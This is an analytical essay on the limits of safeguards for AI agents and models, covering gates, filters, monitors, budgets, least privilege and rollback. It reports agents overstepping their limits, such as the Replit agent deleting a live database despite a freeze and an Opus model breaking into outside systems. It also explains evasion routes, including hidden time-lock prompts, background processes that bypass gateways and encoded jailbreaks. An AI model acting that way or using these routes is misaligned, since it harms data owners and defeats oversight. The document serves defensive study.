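A company can get much of what it wants by changing the rule to "Confirm each payment before making another." A gate can enforce this rule because it only has to track whether a confirmation is outstanding. At most one payment can then be unconfirmed at any time. A system that can hold the money until the confirmation arrives can enforce the original rule, but a gate that only allows or blocks payments can't do this.

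The theorem doesn't apply to noninterference, which means that secrets don't affect what outsiders see, because noninterference depends on comparing several possible runs.

Lemkin's freeze, by contrast, is a rule a gate can enforce. The first forbidden change definitely violates it, and the gate only has to check whether the freeze is on and whether an action would change the protected database. Replit's agent had the rule as text in its prompt, so even after the rule was repeated eleven times, following it was still up to the model.

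Companies may also want to check their rules for mistakes, such as a typo that stops a rule from ever blocking anything. Ray proved that no program can find all such mistakes if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can find them all for a simpler class of rules, which includes daily caps and bans on sending anything after a user revokes access.

### What the agent tries next

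A gate also affects the agent's later behaviour. Suppose two agents try to delete a live database. When the gate blocks them, one reports the problem and stops, while the other looks for another way to delete the data. Without a gate, both delete the database at the first attempt, so recordings made without a gate would look the same. Ray proved that such recordings, even combined with the judge's error rates, can't in general show how well a gate will work in use.

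Ray therefore reran an agent with a gate in place, using 949 test episodes for each condition:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls the gate stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gate** | 45 | 25.4% | |
| **Gate with a 7B judge** | 30 | 24.3% | 12% |
| **Gate with a 3B judge** | 4 | 18.0% | 78% |

The 3B gate was much safer mainly because it stopped most of what the agent tried to do. The improvement with the 7B gate could be due to chance.

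A separate comparison of 389 matched episodes shows how replaying recorded runs can mislead. With the 7B gate, 29 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 22 that had failed without it succeeded. A replay could have counted the 29 new failures but not the 22 new successes. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, but if the agent's choices were partly random, some of those successes may have had nothing to do with the gate.

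Developers should therefore test a gate with a live agent and give the agent a safe way to abandon its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A gate that only blocks actions could leave an agent in a similar position.

### Judging and predicting effects

Some newer tools try to work out what a command will do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) describes a gate with 170 hand-written rules that can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The gate first rewrites disguised commands into plainer forms. It also tracks sequences of actions, such as reading a password file, encoding the contents and sending them out.

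Yang compared it with simpler methods on 300 scenarios. A miss here is a dangerous action that goes ahead, with or without a warning, and a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action:

| | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 simple text patterns** | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| **DeepSeek-V3 as judge** | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 s |
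| **AgentTrust's rules** | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| **AgentTrust's rules and DeepSeek-V3** | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 s |

The combination in the last row gave fewer correct verdicts than the rules alone, but it would be the better choice for an agent with access to live customer data. It missed one dangerous action in 125, compared with one in 19 for the rules. On a second set of 630 scenarios, adding the model cut misses from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%.

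These figures probably overstate how well the rules work, because Yang wrote both the gate and the scenarios, and added rules when the second set exposed gaps. An early version with only 22 rules gave the correct verdict on 44.3% of the 300 scenarios, so the gate's accuracy depends a lot on whether somebody has thought of a given danger. A rule for "npm run db:push" would also be hard to write, because "npm run" carries out whatever instructions the project's files list under the name "db:push".

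Many of DeepSeek-V3's false alarms were about routine commands aimed at staging servers, which companies use to test software before release. The model flagged these commands because it hadn't been told which servers were live, the same problem Lemkin ran into. Yang suggests adding that information to the judge's prompt.

Another approach is to predict harm several steps ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate how often one situation leads to another. In one example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The monitor then calculates the chance that the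 robot will never reach a dangerous situation, and steps in when that chance falls below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent. "Stop" means that ProbGuard ended the task, and "rethink" means that it warned the agent and let it continue:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| **Stop below 30%** | 29.2% | 49.0% |
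| **Stop below 50%** | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| **Stop below 90%** | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| **Rethink below 90%** | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Letting the agent rethink kept it far more useful than stopping it at the same threshold, but it was still unsafe in about one run in seven.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in the seven scenarios tested. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came as little as 0.01 seconds and as much as 15.8 seconds before the violation. At 70%, the longest warning came 38.7 seconds before, but ProbGuard also raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

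Prediction works best when danger builds gradually, as with an unattended stove. The Replit agent went from an empty query result to a destructive command with little in between. A few dozen ordinary programming sessions might include no deletion like that, so a model trained on them might assign it a very low probability.

### Actions that never reach the gate

These tools can check only the actions that pass through them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them eight common arrangements of controls would check. Many companies use a gateway, which sits between the agent and its tool servers. The simplest kind checks only one of the 15 paths. A shell command like the one in the Replit case wouldn't pass through it, but would usually pass through permission checks inside the host program.

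Five paths escape every arrangement except a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They include scheduling a job to run later and starting a background process that continues after the original command finishes. Adding more gateways doesn't help because none of these paths passes through one.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions, covering four of the paths, and compared each control's records with what the kernel had observed. A gateway and permission controls in the host together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

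Together, the two would apparently have checked 14 of the 15 actions. But a kernel-level control receives only low-level details such as file names and network addresses, so it may be unable to link an action to its task. "Checked" here means that a control examined the action, whether or not its decision was right. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs and still need testing.

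This limits what Ray's theorem means in practice. A gate can perfectly enforce a daily cap on the transfers that pass through it, while the agent makes another transfer through a script that bypasses the gate.

### Keeping the agent away from live data

A company can avoid some of these problems by limiting the damage a wrong command can do. Replit now denies its agent write access to production databases, an approach security engineers call least privilege. The agent can usually read live data through a read-only copy, but its experiments affect only the development database. If it runs the same destructive command today, the worst result should be a lost test database. This protection doesn't depend on the gate flagging the command as dangerous.

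The protection has gaps. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the live system, and waits for approval. But if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the data in it. A user who approves updates without reading them could lose data this way. An app may also use an outside database instead of the one Replit manages, and Replit's documentation explains how to check for this.

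Separating test and live environments protects data only if the separation holds. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov presents the case as a warning about unlimited permissions.

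Least privilege also prevents some useful work. An agent without write access can't repair a live database overnight, and some companies want an agent for that purpose. They could give it temporary write access to one table, or have it write the repair and ask an engineer to approve it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

If an agent needs access to live data, backups limit the damage. A company that backs up its database at 2 a.m. and loses it at 4 p.m. can restore everything except the last 14 hours of changes. More frequent backups shorten that gap. The backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, and the company has to know how to restore them without the agent's help. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include an app's code, the conversation with the agent and connected databases.

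Another option is to delay the final step. When a user removes a production database, Replit disables it but keeps the data for seven days, and its support staff can restore it in that time. This takes some storage and helps only if somebody notices the mistake within the week. A company could delay outgoing emails or large payments in the same way, though customers would have to wait longer for them.

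*Cordon* (2026) extends this idea to whole tasks. Its system lets an agent make reversible changes but holds back outside effects such as emails. It checks the whole sequence of steps before making the changes permanent and releasing those effects. This can reveal a problem that no single step shows, such as an agent reading a confidential file and later writing to an outsider. In tests on harmful and harmless tasks, Cordon caught multi-step violations that existing defences missed and reduced failures with irreversible effects, but it required a modest number of extra approvals and added some delay.

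Holding effects back is harder when the next step depends on a real response. An agent can't choose a hotel near the conference until the organisers confirm the place, which they can't do until they receive the request. For such cases, *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a conference ticket, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The company may still have to pay cancellation fees. The recovery plan could also be wrong, because a language model writes it.

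Recovery can cause new damage if the agent doesn't know what has already happened. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The bank may have made the payment or never received the request. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from such faults, therefore tracks each request, the change it makes on the remote service, and whether the result is what the task required. A test that checks only the agent's final answer could pass an agent that paid twice and fail one that sensibly stopped.

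Few agents have any of these abilities. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of them, about 6%. Most work on rollback concerns the agent's own memory or an unfinished task, and ways to undo external effects such as payments and deletions are even rarer.

An agent's own context is easy to roll back, because the host can simply delete the latest part of it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts this with changes to the outside world, which can be rolled back only in part. How much depends on the action:

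| Action | What the company can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading a public web page** | Nothing needs restoring | The cost of the call |
| **Deleting database records** | The records in the last backup | Lost recent changes, hours of downtime |
| **Making a payment** | The money, if the recipient returns it | Fees and delay |
| **Sending confidential data** | Passwords and keys, by replacing them | The recipient's knowledge of everything else |
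| **Publishing harmful software** | The public page, by removing the software | Copies on other people's computers |

A gate could use such a classification to let reversible actions through quickly and ask a person about the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common format for developers to declare how reversible each tool's actions are, with data disclosure treated separately. The Model Context Protocol already lets tool makers label actions as read-only or destructive. A malicious tool maker could label a deletion as read-only, and the protocol's specification warns against relying on labels from untrusted sources.

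One incident can combine reversible and irreversible effects. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked could restore the deleted records if it had a good backup, but it could not undo the bulk download of its users' data.

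## Which harms each safeguard cannot stop

Some failures in these six cases would remain however good the tools became, but others came from tools that will probably improve. FIDES completed far more travel tasks with a stronger model, and a judge with 7 billion parameters could use context that one with 3 billion couldn't.

Even with unlimited computing power and perfect judgement, a safeguard could not stop some harms without more evidence. A filter would have to treat a command that clears a test database the same way as the identical command on a live one. A monitor couldn't distinguish Dana's three accounts from three curious visitors, or work out how Maya's month would have gone without the chatbot. The text doesn't contain the deciding fact in these cases, so the company has to get it elsewhere, for example from the database's address, a verified identity or a randomised trial.

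There are also harms that someone could in principle recognise from the text alone, but only with more computing than a filter can afford.

### Prompts that a fast filter can't sort

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about the limits of filtering, the first of which is about filters on prompts. A company wants such a filter to use much less compute than the model, since it has to check every request. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), adds that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter.

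The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, such as ordinary users' questions. For each such source, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If such a filter passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it will also pass about 99% of the harmful ones. The attacker doesn't need a secret arrangement with the model or its maker.

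The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to make but slow to open. Opening it takes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help much. The proof uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt, much as an intruder might hide model weights in ordinary answers. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but to the filter and anyone else without that time, the word choices look like the normal randomness of language.

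The theorem doesn't specify exactly how much faster than the model a filter must be for the result to apply. If the model takes about *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model takes a trillion steps and the filter takes a hundredth of that, or 10 billion. If ε were 0.95, *t*^ε would be about 250 billion, and the filter would be well below it. If ε were 0.5, *t*^ε would be only a million, and the theorem wouldn't apply to this filter. A company therefore can't determine from the theorem alone whether its filter is big enough.

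The proof also depends on a particular puzzle, which uses the same mathematics as RSA encryption. Anyone who could quickly find the two prime factors of a certain large number could solve the puzzle almost at once. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advising people to assume that RSA is among them.

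If a filter could exploit such a weakness with little computation, this version of the proof would fail. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on a problem called learning with errors, which they believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with those puzzles.

### Harm that shows only later

The second theorem is about filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. Suppose an honest model writes business plans. Ball and colleagues prove that there is another model, about equally fast, whose answers to harmful requests are all harmful by some measure of harm, yet no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the honest model's business plans.

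A filter with more computing power than the model can still fail, because the measure of harm represents an answer's eventual effect in the world and may take far longer to compute than either of them can run. Ball and colleagues give the example of a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. In the proof, the harm depends on a message locked inside the answer, and the time needed to unlock it grows exponentially with the time the model takes to write the answer.

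The paper concludes that we can ultimately judge how harmful an output is only by carrying it out in the world. This is true of the measure of harm used in the proof, but much too broad for harm in general, since a chemist can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent without making the agent.

### Constructed models and real filters

Both theorems show that certain models exist, but not that any company sells one. The model in the first proof has a mode in which it opens the puzzle, compares the result with a built-in list of harmful requests and answers if it finds a match. On harmless prompts it almost always behaves normally. Ball and colleagues admit that this design "may seem contrived". The harm measure in the second proof is artificial too. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is a good introduction to the first theorem, but its title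 overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work for every model, so one model on which it fails is enough to make their case. By this argument, a regulator shouldn't accept an arbitrary model on the grounds that a filter checks its prompts. The argument is much weaker against a company that filters a model it trained and can inspect.

Sabotage would make the constructed model less far-fetched. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues prove that if a model shares a secret key with attackers, no filter limited to a realistic amount of computing can recognise the attackers' prompts, even if the filter is slower than the model. This result needs a much weaker cryptographic assumption, but someone would still have to plant the key.

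The first theorem also doesn't cover a filter that uses activations the model has already computed, like the probe in Anthropic's newer filter. The probe might still miss a hidden request, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

Filters stop a lot of misuse. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 blocked 66% of the prompts and ShieldGemma blocked 21%. The researchers then passed the remaining prompts to models tuned to answer harmful questions and ran the same filter on the answers. Over both stages, Llama Guard 2 stopped 77% to 80% of the attempts, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma stopped 29% to 34%. Anthropic's newer filter did far better against hired testers.

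When the researchers lightly encoded the prompts, the share that got past Llama Guard rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%. They present this as practical support for the theory. But a better filter could learn to undo encodings this simple, so the result mostly shows that current tools are weak.

### Perfect rules for text and for actions

Some rules about text cannot be enforced perfectly, even with unlimited computing time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

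A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file doesn't, because no algorithm can determine from the text of every possible program whether it will delete one. Any filter meant to enforce such a ban will therefore misclassify infinitely many programs.

Nearly all of those mistakes may be on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output less than, say, once in a billion times. However, there's no general method for finding that filter. Limiting output length also makes an exact filter possible in principle, though it may be impractical to build.

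The result is more useful as an argument for pre-execution gates. A gate can let a program run and refuse a file deletion when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program will delete the file. This works perfectly only if the operator names the forbidden actions and the gate can observe and stop every one. This fits Ray's account of which rules gates can enforce.

The gate loses this advantage when the harm lies in delivering a text to someone. It then has to judge the text before releasing it, and so has the same problem as a filter. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules of this kind as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and adversary.

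### Loss before anyone responds

Consequence-based safeguards have limits that are easier to calculate. Let *B* be the budget, *h* the rate at which harm accumulates, *d* the detection delay and *r* the time it takes to respond after the alarm. Then

loss before the response ≤ min(*B*, *h* × (*d* + *r*)).

The agent that kept trying to repair a corrupted value cost about $50,000 in an hour, or roughly $830 a minute. If a monitor raises an alarm after 10 minutes and an engineer takes another 20 to stop the agent, the loss is at most $830 × 30 = $24,900. A $500 budget limits the loss to $500. Without the budget, the monitor and the engineer would together have to stop the agent within 36 seconds to keep the loss that low.

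A rate limit reduces *h* and a better monitor reduces *d*, so their effects multiply. Suppose an intruder can take 5 GB a day of a 1 TB model, and the company needs 20 days to notice and respond. The intruder gets 100 GB, or a tenth of the model. If the company halves both the rate and the total delay, the intruder gets 25 GB.

The budget in the formula has to count the harm. A $500 spending cap doesn't limit how many customer records an agent deletes. The response also has to end the harm. Blocking an agent after it leaks a password doesn't stop a thief from using the password.

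If the whole loss happens at once, as in the deletion at PocketOS, only a safeguard that acts beforehand, such as a gate, can prevent it.

Real delays can be long. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, dates the earliest activity the company observed in the campaign to the first week of July, so detection and response took up to about 13 weeks. Moonshot's traffic to Claude ran at almost 30,000 exchanges a day in one ten-day period. At that pace, a campaign would collect about 2.7 million exchanges in 13 weeks.

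### Thousands of accounts under the limit

An attacker can also stay within every limit and open more accounts. With *N* accounts, each using its full permitted rate ρ for a time *H*, the total is

*N* × ρ × *H*.

Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. If each account sent six requests a day, the average for Moonshot's accounts in a later campaign, they would collect 14.4 million answers in 100 days (24,000 × 6 × 100), nearly as many as the actual campaigns collected. To hold the same accounts to a million answers in that time, Anthropic would have to limit each one to about one request every two and a half days.

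Budgets have the same weakness. A $500 monthly cap on each of 24,000 accounts allows $12 million of use a month. Both terms in the loss formula grow in proportion to *N* unless the company can connect the accounts and apply one limit to the whole group.

It can also make each account more expensive. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up and lasts 100 days. At six requests a day, it supplies 600 answers and adds less than a cent to the cost of each. If the company finds and bans such accounts after ten days on average, the added cost rises to about eight cents. That would matter to someone who wants millions of answers, but not to Dana, who needs only three.

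A ban may not end the harm either. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that distillers' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider tries to block them. Distillers also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many people are involved.

### A hundred harmful sessions in ten million

Linking accounts and investigating them requires alarms that are usually right. This is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones:

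- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, the alarms take almost 1,700 hours to review. If the 10 million sessions are a single day's traffic, the company needs about 210 full-time reviewers. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable when the harm is common. If 1% of the 10 million sessions were part of a distillation campaign, the monitor would raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be real. A low false-alarm rate is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an alarm unless one also knows how common the harm is.

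According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's charge for blocked requests can fall on legitimate customers, who then pay and get no answer. At a false-alarm rate just under 0.1%, this would affect nearly 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests.

### Seven threats and five safeguards

The table below assumes that each safeguard works as intended and that any attacker knows about it. "Stops" means the safeguard can prevent the harm, "bounds" means it limits the amount of harm, and "only records" means it leaves evidence after the harm is done. "Blind" means the facts the safeguard checks don't distinguish the harmful case from a harmless one.

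| | Content filter | Budget | Rate limit | Runtime monitor | Pre-execution gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly use** | Blind: each step looks relevant | Bounds: caps the bill | Bounds: slows the spending | Bounds: costs grow until someone responds | Bounds: can refuse the next paid call |
| **Short secrets** | Blind: encoding hides them | Blind: a key has only 256 bits | Blind: one message is enough | Only records: the secret has left | Stops: can refuse the recipient, on routes it covers |
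| **Very large files** | Blind: word choices can carry the data | Bounds: caps the data sent out | Bounds: theft may take months | Bounds: can catch a theft partway | Stops direct copies, but is blind to data hidden in answers |
| **Assembled knowledge** | Blind: each piece is harmless | Bounds mass copying, but is blind to a few questions | Bounds mass copying, but is blind to a few questions | Stops, if one history contains enough of the pieces | Blind: each step is permitted |
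| **Slow influence on people** | Blind: each reply may be good advice | Bounds the exposure, but is blind to the effect | Bounds the exposure, but is blind to the effect | Only records: the person has already changed | Blind: there is no tool call to check |
| **Single irreversible acts** | Blind: the same command may be safe elsewhere | Blind: one call costs almost nothing | Blind: it has to allow at least one call | Only records: the act is over | Stops, if the action passes through it |
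| **Harmful text itself** | Stops most attempts | Blind: one answer costs cents | Blind: one answer is enough | Only records: the reader has the answer | Blind: there is no tool call to check |

Some of these ratings are debatable. A filter can catch a password that an agent sends in plain text, and a classifier that reads a whole conversation may detect signs of dependence early enough for a company to step in. A monitor that allows or blocks an action beforehand counts as a gate, so "runtime monitor" here means one that raises an alarm afterward.

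### One answer that costs ten cents

Consequence-based safeguards do worst on the last row of the table. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 2,000 tokens of working instructions for a biological weapon. At Fable 5's launch price, that output costs ten cents. It is about eight kilobytes of text, a tiny part of the traffic from a data centre that sends out 1,000 GB a day. The person needs only one account and a few minutes.

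The loss formula doesn't help either, because the harm happens where the provider can't watch, possibly months later, and the provider may never learn that its chatbot was involved. A budget small enough to block an answer that costs ten cents would also block almost every other answer.

A low average error rate isn't enough to make such a harm acceptable. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each such answer causes at least λ in damage, then

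expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

In the earlier example of 100 harmful sessions in 10 million, if the filter misses 5% of the harmful sessions and each miss causes $100 million in damage, the expected loss is at least 0.00001 × 0.05 × $100 million = $50 per session, or $500 million in total. The loss is this large even if the filter classifies 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

The company therefore has to rely on filters, on training the model to refuse, and on limiting who can use the model's most dangerous abilities. The limits on what fast outside filters can do also matter more here than for runaway bills or deleted databases, because no cap or gate contains the damage when the filter fails.

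### Combinations that work and combinations that don't

A limit on attempts can make a good filter much more effective. Suppose a filter misses one harmful prompt in 1,000, and its misses are independent. An attacker with unlimited attempts has an even chance of success after about 700. If the company closes each account after 20 attempts, the chance of success from one account is about 2%. But an attacker with 35 accounts gets 700 attempts and an even chance again, so the company still needs to link accounts that belong to the same attacker.

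A rate limit can also protect a short secret if the company changes it often. Suppose an agent leaks a 256-bit key at one bit per message and 50 messages a day. If the company replaces the key every two days, the thief gets at most 100 bits of any one key, and the remaining 156 are far too many to guess. Changing the key every two days no longer works if each message can carry eight bits, because the thief gets the whole key within a day.

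Gates and budgets complement each other in agents. A gate can stop the one command that would delete a live database, while a budget limits the harm from a long series of permitted calls. Neither checks whether the text an agent sends to a customer is dangerous, so an agent that writes to the public also needs a filter.

Other combinations add less protection than they seem to. In tests by Ball and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 66% of the jailbreak prompts but only 33% to 41% of the answers to the prompts it had missed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because prompts and answers are different kinds of text. Still, a second pass by the same filter is probably less useful, since the remaining attempts are the ones it is worst at detecting. If a spending cap and a rate limit both apply to single accounts, an attacker can get around both by using several accounts. A guard model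 that reads the same poisoned web page as the agent may be misled by the same instructions.

A second check can remove far fewer false alarms if it shares the first check's weaknesses. Suppose the company in the base-rate example runs a second check on every alarm, with the same error rates as the first. If the two checks err independently, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, which a few people could review in a day or two. But if half of the harmless sessions that trigger the first check also trigger the second, about 5,000 false alarms remain.

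A second check is therefore most useful when it relies on different evidence, such as payment details for distillation or the database's address for a dangerous command. A second source of evidence is much harder to find for someone like Maya, because a provider's records contain only her own account and the chatbot's replies.
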